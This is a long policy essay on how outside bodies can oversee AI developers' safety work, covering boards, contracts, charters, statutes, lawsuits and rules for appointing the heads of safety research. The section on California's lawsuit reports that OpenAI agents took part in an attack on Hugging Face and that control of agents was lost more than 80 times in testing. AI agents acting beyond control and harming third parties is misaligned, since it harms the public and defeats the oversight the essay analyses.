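On 26 March 2019, Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, with eight outside members and four meetings planned for that year. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. The objections came from Google's own staff, so management had little reason to defend the council.

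Axon's ethics board lasted longer and had some influence. In 2019 Axon accepted its advice not to put facial recognition on police body cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers, the company's electric stun weapons. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine members resigned, which embarrassed Axon enough that it paused the project. But they could apply this pressure only once, and by resigning they lost their access to Axon's later plans.

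DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought in 2014, appointed a panel of independent reviewers in 2016 for its work with British hospitals. The reviewers could commission their own audits, and they published critical reports in 2017 and 2018. In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over DeepMind's hospital software team, and the panel ended. DeepMind said the structure had suited a British operation but would probably not suit a global one. Moving the team was enough to end the oversight, without the company having to reject a finding or dismiss a reviewer. To survive a reorganisation, an agreement therefore has to bind whichever company takes over the research.

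### Contracts

A contract is the simplest way to turn a pledge into a legal duty. Either side can enforce it in court, and changing it before it expires requires both sides to agree. Contracts of this kind give the US Department of Energy the right to approve laboratory directors.

Outside testers of AI models have much weaker terms. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, that companies now grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and for one release at a time. A developer that dislikes a tester's findings can choose not to invite the tester back. They recommend multi-year agreements that tie the developer's funding to access, including access to models used only inside the company, so that the developer cannot quietly withdraw either.

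Even a long contract may be cheap to break. Courts normally award the injured party what it lost. An evaluator that a developer shuts out may lose only its fee, while the danger falls on members of the public who did not sign anything. Lawyers have several partial remedies:

- The parties can agree in advance on a sum payable for each breach. American courts will enforce a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not a sum that they regard as a punishment.
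- The contract can say that money would be an inadequate remedy, which helps the evaluator ask a court to order access. The court may still refuse.
- The contract can give someone else a right to sue, such as a government testing institute. A small evaluator may not want to take its main client to court.

A contract that gives an outsider a veto over a board's decisions may be invalid in Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are incorporated. State law puts a company under the direction of its board unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. In 2024 a Delaware judge struck down much of an agreement that required the investment bank Moelis & Company to get its founder's approval for many board decisions. The legislature responded by allowing companies to make such agreements with current or prospective shareholders. An overseer that owns no shares cannot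 be sure that this change protects it, so a veto over the board's decisions is safer in the charter. Ordinary commercial promises, such as a promise to admit evaluators, carry less risk because they leave the board in charge.

### Charters and trusts

A corporate charter is the founding document that a company files with the state. Normally, both the board and the shareholders must approve any change to it. The charter can create a special class of shares whose holder must consent to certain changes, and an overseer could hold those shares.

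Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's commercial arm, OpenAI Group PBC. Their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But Delaware lets only shareholders with a substantial stake, usually at least 2% of the shares, sue to enforce this duty. A member of the public harmed by an unsafe model cannot sue the directors for striking the balance badly.

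Anthropic has gone further with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. At first they could elect one of five directors, and their share was to grow to a majority of the board as time passed and the company raised money.

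The trustees chose Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, made directors chosen by the trust a majority of the board.

Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to need the trustees' agreement. But under what it called failsafe provisions, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without that agreement. Anthropic included these provisions because the arrangement was an experiment and might go wrong. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. The company and some long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms, but the public cannot. How secure the trustees are therefore depends on who owns the voting shares and what those owners want.

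The trust's power over safety research is indirect. The trustees choose directors, the directors supervise the chief executive, and the chief executive supervises the research. Early versions of Anthropic's safety policy required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy, but not to obtain its consent. In February 2026, the company abandoned its promise to pause unilaterally, and the trust did not prevent it. Trustees who disapproved could have replaced directors, but that would have been a drastic response to one policy change.

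### Why OpenAI's board could not remove Sam Altman

Directors' legal powers may not be enough when they act against a chief executive. In November 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, including its commercial business. Investors in that business had no vote on who ran it. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal authority to do so, and no court overturned the decision. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

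OpenAI's board failed because it could not keep the company running without Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal in doubt. Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. If they had gone, the directors would have controlled an organisation with few researchers and uncertain funding.

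The directors weakened their position by giving the public and the staff almost no evidence. They also had no permanent successor ready, and went through two interim chief executives in three days. They might have kept more of the staff with a documented case and a prepared successor, although the financial pressure would have remained.

The episode was an imperfect test of safety oversight. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the previous directors had acted within their discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety. In the same year, two of the former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argued more broadly that a company's own governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure for profit.

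A power to dismiss the chief executive is a poor basis for everyday oversight, because using it threatens the jobs and savings of the staff whose cooperation the overseer needs. They have far less reason to revolt when an overseer delays one release or protects one research budget.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and Altman was at first a member. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. At that stage OpenAI's board could have abolished the committee.

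The committee gained a firmer legal position in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its commercial business. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's non-profit parent held assets that it had to use for charitable purposes. The company therefore wanted assurance that Delaware and California, where it is incorporated and based, would not go to court to block the plan. Both agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions, including these:

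- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group PBC.
- When those directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit. It can require safety measures, including a halt to the release of a model.
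- The committee's chair may not sit on the commercial company's board, but may attend its meetings as an observer.

Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes the California agreement as binding. OpenAI's directors could no longer abolish the committee without risking a dispute with two states. But only the attorneys general can enforce these terms. An outside researcher who believes the committee is failing can complain to them but cannot make them act. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor may have other priorities or agree to different terms.

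In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the non-profit's board and the committee. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Raj (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he also attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

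His appointment gives the committee more technical expertise but doesn't make it external in the way a regulator is. Its members are directors of the non-profit that controls the company, and they depend on OpenAI's staff for much of what they know. They are outside management, though, which matters more for decisions about releases. The committee's legal power over releases doesn't show how it has used that power.

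### State and European laws

Statutes are harder for a developer to escape because only a legislature can change them and they also cover its competitors. Most statutes now in force give outsiders information about a developer's safety practice, but few let anyone stop the developer's work.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They may not punish employees who disclose certain dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

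The law also makes it a violation for a developer to break its own published framework, which was previously only a promise. The developer can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. This gives outsiders some warning but no way to block the change.

New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states' fines are small for companies of this size, so much of the pressure will come from publicity and from lawsuits that use the reports as evidence.

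Two California bills from 2025 addressed outside oversight of AI developers. SB 813, as introduced, would let state-approved private bodies certify a developer's safety practices. A certified developer would gain some protection in court if its model later injured someone, which would give developers a reason to admit an outside body. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct. These measures would make it easier to tell whether an outside body was fit for the role. Neither bill would give the outside body a right to halt a model.

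The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

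A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They also promise to give the people who manage serious risks enough staff, money and computing power, which comes close to protecting a safety budget. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to find its own way to show that it does.

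The Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market. It is less clear whether it covers models used only by the developer's own staff, which limits its value for overseeing safety research, since much of that research takes place before release. The Commission can remove a product from Europe, but it has no general power to halt a training run in California.

### Federal proposals in the United States

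The US government can already stop some models under laws written for other purposes. In June 2026 it used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, against Anthropic. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that these controls covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such powers take effect quickly, but officials can use them without knowing anything about the developer's safety research.

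Presidential orders are an unreliable basis for oversight, because the next president can cancel them. President Joe Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, he signed an order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary review of models before release.

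#### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would require developers of frontier models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, which a new official in the Commerce Department would license. WLRN reports that the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience.

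This would be a real but narrow stop order. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill because it would let the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. But Fathom also asked for the government to have powers to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. This limit matters for incidents like the one at OpenAI, since nobody could have shown in May that a catastrophe was imminent.

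The bill might also remove powers that outsiders already have. It grew out of a larger draft that would override state laws on how companies build AI models, for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that, according to Trahan's office, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315). One national rule would be simpler for developers and harder to avoid by moving to another state, but it would leave outsiders with less power if Congress set weaker duties than the states had.

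By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill. The new version would override only less strict state laws, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

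Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety rules but considers the scope and timing uncertain because a Republican president remains in office. Democrats need Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required to end Senate debate on a bill, and the two-thirds of both houses required to override a veto. Losing Obernolte would make those votes harder to find.

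#### An industry body modelled on FINRA

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a different model, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American securities brokers and is funded by them. Nearly all brokers who deal with the public must join. FINRA can fine or expel members, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. Three days after the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan.

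As Nguyen and colleagues describe the proposal, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the process had been shown to work, companies would have to complete it before deploying a model in the United States. The weak point is the move from voluntary to compulsory testing, because someone has to decide that the process works, and companies that dislike the results have an incentive to say that it does not. A law that set a date for the change would remove that difficulty.

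Nguyen and colleagues think that such a body could work, but they worry about how it would be funded. Credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose debt they rated, and the public lost trust in them during the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit this problem by having more public members than industry members on its board, though public members can have conflicts of interest too. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose dividing the work so that people with no industry funding define what counts as safe, industry pays for shared testing equipment, and public-interest organisations carry out the evaluations.

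It also warns that the science of testing is immature. It favors certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next. Certifying these would bring an industry body closer to overseeing safety research itself, which a thirty-day test before release does not do.

### Court orders

Oversight is hardest for a developer to undo when a court orders it, but someone must first win a case or reach a settlement that a judge approves. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. It does not claim a breach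 of the agreement under which he and another attorney general cleared the company's reorganisation a year earlier.

California's case against OpenAI centres on the July attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. The state's Attorney General argues in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its internal policies. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

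California says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that the company publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the larger number comes from OpenAI's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

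California wants orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants the company to return improperly obtained money and give up profits from the violations, and it seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would come to only $400,000, but judges can count differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, and the total was so high because the company had sent out so many deceptive communications.

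OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him saying that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the incident. He pointed to detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general.

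The two sides disagree most sharply about that last point. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, even a state with legal powers of investigation had trouble learning what happened inside a developer. An attorney general investigates after the event and has to request documents without knowing which ones exist. An overseer already working inside the company would know better what to ask for.

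#### What an order could require

A judge could let OpenAI decide how to make its testing safe, or could order specific changes and appoint someone to check them. The American antitrust case against Microsoft is a precedent for the second approach. Under a 2002 judgment, Microsoft paid for three software experts to monitor its compliance and gave them access to its source code. Microsoft chose one, the government chose another, and those two chose the third. The arrangement lasted until 2011, which shows that outside experts can work within a major software company for years under a court's authority.

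California law sets a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A company of OpenAI's size could easily pay that. A judge can also hold individuals in contempt and jail them, which is a stronger deterrent because the company can't take on that penalty for them.

Private groups can also ask courts for orders. In November 2026 four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same California law as Bonta's suit. An order against all five would address OpenAI's objection that California has singled it out. But unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must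 show that they themselves lost money or property because of the conduct, and they cannot collect civil penalties.

### Why a developer might agree, and why it might change its mind

A developer that accepts an overseer gives up some freedom, but it can gain trust and a stronger legal position. Large customers and governments cannot easily check a developer's safety claims, and an independent body with real access could vouch for them. Outside review may also help a company in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. OpenAI cited independent reports in its answer to California. SB 813 would have offered developers legal protection in exchange for certification.

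Companies may also agree to avoid stricter regulation. The accord followed a summer in which members of Congress proposed shutdown mechanisms for advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. An auditor of the company's own choosing was a small concession compared with those proposals. The accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, so it could become a first draft of binding rules or a reason for Congress to wait.

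A developer's strongest motive for consenting to oversight may be to bind its competitors to the same rules. Private agreements cannot fully do this, because companies that agree with each other to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. A statute, or an industry body under government supervision, would reduce that risk and also cover companies that don't want to take part.

Each of these motives can fade. A company that agreed to oversight after a scandal needs it less once the public loses interest. One that wanted to bind its rivals may withdraw if they refuse to join. Political pressure is also inconsistent. Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump suggested that the rules AI leaders were asking for would bankrupt their own companies, and he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

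States have mixed incentives as well. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a later attorney general might hesitate to weaken companies that pay for so much of the state's spending.

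Consent is most useful if the developer gives up the power to withdraw its consent while it still has a reason to agree. OpenAI accepted its 2025 conditions because it wanted two states to clear its reorganisation. The states lost that bargaining power once they cleared it, but the written conditions remained. If OpenAI had only promised to keep the Safety and Security Committee, it could have dissolved the committee afterwards.

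Timing matters in the same way for the September 2026 pledges. Anthropic and OpenAI could sign multi-year contracts with evaluators now, with terms that bind any successor company and set a penalty for withdrawing access. Changing their charters would take longer because shareholders would have to vote. Investors are more likely to accept an overseer with a limited power, such as a veto over dismissing the head of safety research, than one that could stop the company's main product. The agreement also needs a way to replace an overseer that performs badly. Otherwise, a developer with a legitimate complaint about one evaluator will have a reason to end oversight altogether.

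## Who appoints and removes the heads of safety research

A veto over the dismissal of the head of safety research is one of the cheaper powers a developer can give away. A contract has to say which posts it covers, though, and most developers divide the work among several people. Three posts matter most:

- The head of alignment chooses which alignment research the developer does and which projects it drops.
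- The head of evaluations decides what to test for, how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability, and when a result counts as a warning. OpenAI has called this post head of preparedness.
- The chair of the internal safety advisory group weighs the evidence before a release and recommends what management should do. This person also influences how much of the evidence reaches the board.

Job titles vary between companies and change often, so a contract should define each post by its duties.

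### Six powers over a post

| Power | What the overseer does | What management can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Gives an opinion on a candidate | Appoint anyone |
| Shortlist | Draws up a list of acceptable candidates | Choose from the list |
| Ratification | Approves a candidate before the appointment takes effect | Decide whom to put forward |
| Veto | Objects within a set period, or the appointment stands | Decide whom to put forward |
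| Direct appointment | Chooses the holder | Set the holder's pay, staff and budget, unless other rules prevent it |
| Consent to dismissal | Agrees before management removes or reassigns the holder | Choose the holder in the first place |

An appointment that needs the overseer's ratification is blocked if the overseer does not respond, while one subject only to a veto goes ahead. Ratification is therefore safer for an overseer with few staff, but a developer worried about delay will prefer a veto with a short deadline.

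Direct appointment by the overseer is the strongest power, but it suits research posts poorly. Colleagues may not cooperate with a head of alignment whom management did not want, and an overseer that picked the person will be slow to admit a mistake. Direct appointment would work better for one or two seats on the advisory group, because its members judge other people's work and do not manage a large team.

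For the head of alignment, an overseer's power to block a dismissal is probably more useful than a say in the appointment. Outsiders may struggle to rank candidates in such a new field, but they can ask why a company wants to remove someone. The head of evaluations and the advisory chair produce or filter the evidence used to decide on releases, so an overseer has good reason to want to approve both appointments and dismissals for those two posts.

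### Caputo's proposal

Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed protecting safety teams the way American law has protected independent agencies. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo 2024) takes the Federal Reserve as a model. Its governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. The Federal Reserve also pays its own costs from interest on government securities, so Congress cannot pressure it through the annual budget.

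Caputo applied this to OpenAI's Preparedness Team, which tested models for dangerous abilities, and its Safety Advisory Group, which received the team's reports. By his account, the chief executive appointed the group's members and chair after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and neither body had any protection against removal. If the team found a risk and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board could overrule the chief executive, but it got its information from people the chief executive had chosen.

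He suggested that the board ratify appointments, that members of both bodies be protected from removal, and that the company fund their work with reserved money that did not depend on its continued growth. People who stood up to the chief executive would then have less reason to fear for their jobs.

Caputo accepts that this would slow decisions and use resources that could go into beneficial products. He also notes that American courts have become less friendly to independent agencies since *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not shield the single director of a consumer finance agency from dismissal by the president. That ruling rests on the president's constitutional control of the executive branch, so it does not stop a private company from limiting its chief executive's powers by contract or charter.

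The proposal's weak point is the board, because ratification adds little if the directors defer to the chief executive, as they may be inclined to do at OpenAI after the failed dismissal of 2023. An overseer outside the company could hold the same power. Caputo himself thinks some external regulation would still be necessary.

### What the developers' rules provide now

OpenAI's published rules on appointments have become slightly weaker since Caputo wrote. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a designee appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair. The rules do not mention consulting the board about these appointments or protecting anyone from removal. Members serve for one year and management may reappoint them, so a member who wants another term depends on the executives whose plans the group assesses. The chair makes any final decision the group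 needs. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information from management.

Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, reported that the framework did not name the group's members and that a company spokesperson identified Sandhini Agarwal as the chair.

These rules may be about to change. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still referred readers to them for details of how the company decides on deployments, but in August Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, says the company's decisions about risk "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. The 2025 rules assigned the group to review every deployment they covered. The new wording may just be imprecise, but an overseer should ask whether the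 review is still compulsory.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 commits the company to maintaining the position of Responsible Scaling Officer, and a later version describes its governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones. This does not by itself protect the person who holds the position. AI Productivity, a website on AI tools, reports that Jared Kaplan took over the role from Sam McCandlish in 2024. Both co-founded Anthropic. A founder is harder to remove than an ordinary employee, but usually also has a large financial stake in the company's growth.

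Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are outsiders, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers the company selects (Anthropic, 2026). This form of ratification covers outside reviewers but not employees. A short amendment would be enough to extend it to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Google DeepMind's rules are the hardest to assess. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves decisions about acceptable risk to "the appropriate governance function", without naming a body or a post. A member of the research organisation GovAI complains in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

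Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page lists a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer and a vice president, and an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg. Google (2026) adds that a Launch Review forum approves model releases, and that senior managers and directors of Alphabet, the parent company, sit on an AGI Futures Council. An outsider negotiating a say over appointments would first have to find out which of these bodies makes the important decisions.

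Two existing bodies, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, could ratify appointments. The Foundation describes its committee as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI.

### Why the default outcome matters as much as the veto

If an overseer can veto the developer's choice of a head of evaluations, the veto's effect on that choice depends on who does the job while the two sides disagree.

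The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal set out the agenda-setter model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), using votes on school budgets. In the model, one side makes a proposal and the other can only accept or reject it. If the second side rejects it, a default outcome takes effect. A school board that wants a large budget can get voters to approve more than they would like if the default is too small to run the schools properly.

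The following example is illustrative. Candidates differ only in caution, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer wants a head at 0.2 and the overseer wants one at 0.8, and each prefers candidates closer to its own ideal. The developer makes a single proposal. If *d* is the caution of the default outcome, the overseer will accept a candidate *x* whenever

|*x* − 0.8| ≤ |*d* − 0.8|

The candidate must be at least as close to the overseer's ideal as the default is. The developer proposes the acceptable candidate closest to 0.2.

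| Default outcome if they do not agree | Candidates the overseer accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An acting head at 0.1 | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.2 |
| An acting head at 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.5 |
| An acting head at 0.8 | 0.8 only | 0.8 |
| Work halts while the post is empty, which counts as 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 |

In the first case, the developer gets exactly the person it wanted, despite the veto. The overseer dislikes a head at 0.2, but rejecting that candidate would leave someone even less cautious in charge. A developer that can appoint the acting head can create this situation whenever it likes.

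The overseer can do better than the harshest default, a complete halt. Because the overseer would also rather avoid a halt, the developer can exploit this default by offering 0.6. An acting head at 0.6 would produce the same result without stopping any work, and one at 0.8 would do better. When the two sides agree on a new head, they should therefore also agree on a deputy who takes over if the post falls vacant. They are more likely to settle on someone reasonable then, because neither knows what the next dispute will be about.

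The same reasoning shows the limits of a shortlist, where the overseer proposes candidates and the developer can reject them all. If the default is an acting head at 0.1, the developer will accept nobody above 0.3, so the overseer gains very little by writing the list. If the default is a halt, the developer will accept even the overseer's ideal candidate at 0.8.

The model simplifies by assuming that both sides know how cautious each candidate is, that suitable people exist at every point on the scale, and that the developer makes only one proposal. It also ignores differences in skill, though a brilliant researcher at 0.5 may find more dangers than a mediocre one at 0.8. If the developer can keep making proposals, the side less harmed by delay has the advantage. An empty post does the developer almost no harm if releases continue in the meantime, but a great deal if no release can go ahead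 without the signature of a properly appointed head.

### Removal for cause

A say in appointing the head of safety research does little good if management can dismiss that person a month later. In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, an employer can normally dismiss someone at any time without giving a reason, unless a contract provides otherwise.

American statutes often allow removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A developer's list of grounds for removal could include serious misconduct, a breach of security, long-term incapacity and persistent failure to do the work. It should also state what is not a ground for removal, such as an unwelcome finding, a disagreement with management or a delay to a product.

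Poor performance is the hardest ground for removal to handle. A company that couldn't remove a weak head of alignment would be less safe, but poor performance is also the easiest accusation to make against someone who causes trouble. The overseer should therefore decide whether the ground applies, after reading the company's written reasons and hearing from the head in private. For urgent misconduct, management could suspend the head immediately and tell the overseer the same day, much as the US Department of Energy lets its laboratory contractors do.

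Other industries already have rules of this type. EU data protection law forbids a company to dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job. EU banking law requires the supervisory side of a bank's board to approve the removal of the head of risk management. Both rules show that large companies can operate with senior staff whom the chief executive cannot freely dismiss, though neither gives the decision to an outsider.

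Formal protection against dismissal may fail if enforcement is slow. If a head of evaluations is fired before a dangerous release and wins a lawsuit two years after it, the ruling comes too late to protect anyone from that release. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission without alleging any of the causes for removal listed in its statute. The Supreme Court let him keep one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, out of office while it considered her case.

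American courts rarely order a private employer to reinstate someone it has dismissed, so the contract should specify what happens at the company while a removal is in dispute. The simplest rule is that the head of safety research stays in post until the overseer agrees to the removal, and until then only the head can validly sign risk assessments. A developer that ignored this rule would have no valid assessment to show its customers, its insurers or a regulator.

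### Does more power lead to weaker appointments?

Critics object that if the head of evaluations can block a release, executives will look for someone unlikely to use that power. The fair comparison is then between a compliant head with a veto and a more independent one who can only persuade.

Giving the head of safety research a veto could backfire if it leads executives to appoint someone more compliant. In a hypothetical case, an independent head without a veto might spot eight of ten serious problems and persuade management to fix four of them, while a compliant head with a veto might spot only three and block all three. The veto would make the company less safe, even though its rules would look stronger. Protecting the head from removal can have the same effect, since executives will take more care to choose someone compliant when they cannot undo the appointment.

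Nobody has tested this at an AI developer, so its size is unknown. There are several replies to the objection, some stronger than others.

Executives already have reasons to avoid appointing independent people, since a researcher without a veto can still resign in public or talk to journalists. This weakens the objection that a veto would discourage independent appointments, but doesn't remove it, because a veto gives executives a further reason.

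Outside ratification is better because management no longer chooses alone. It works only if the overseer can recognise a candidate who would defer to management, and if the default outcome does not favour management. The overseer may also approve people who sound cautious but lack technical skill. It should read candidates' past work and speak confidentially to their former colleagues.

Long terms that management cannot renew also help, because someone who does not need reappointment has less reason to please whoever appointed them. OpenAI's one-year renewable terms for its advisory group have the opposite effect.

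The most convincing reply is to separate finding problems from blocking releases. The overseer would hold the veto, and the head of evaluations would have a secure job and the right to report directly to the overseer. Executives would then have less reason to fear an independent head, and the company could still hire for skill. They would still have some reason, since a good head would give the overseer evidence for a veto. The objection is therefore a good argument against giving a veto to someone management alone appoints, but a much weaker one against requiring consent to dismiss the head.

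### Ways around the rules

A developer can follow every rule on dismissing a head of safety research and still take away that person's influence. The history of OpenAI's Preparedness team shows how this can happen, whatever the company's reasons were.

In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning without announcing it. An unnamed former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post by April 2025 to work on healthcare applications. By then OpenAI had spread the team's work across several groups.

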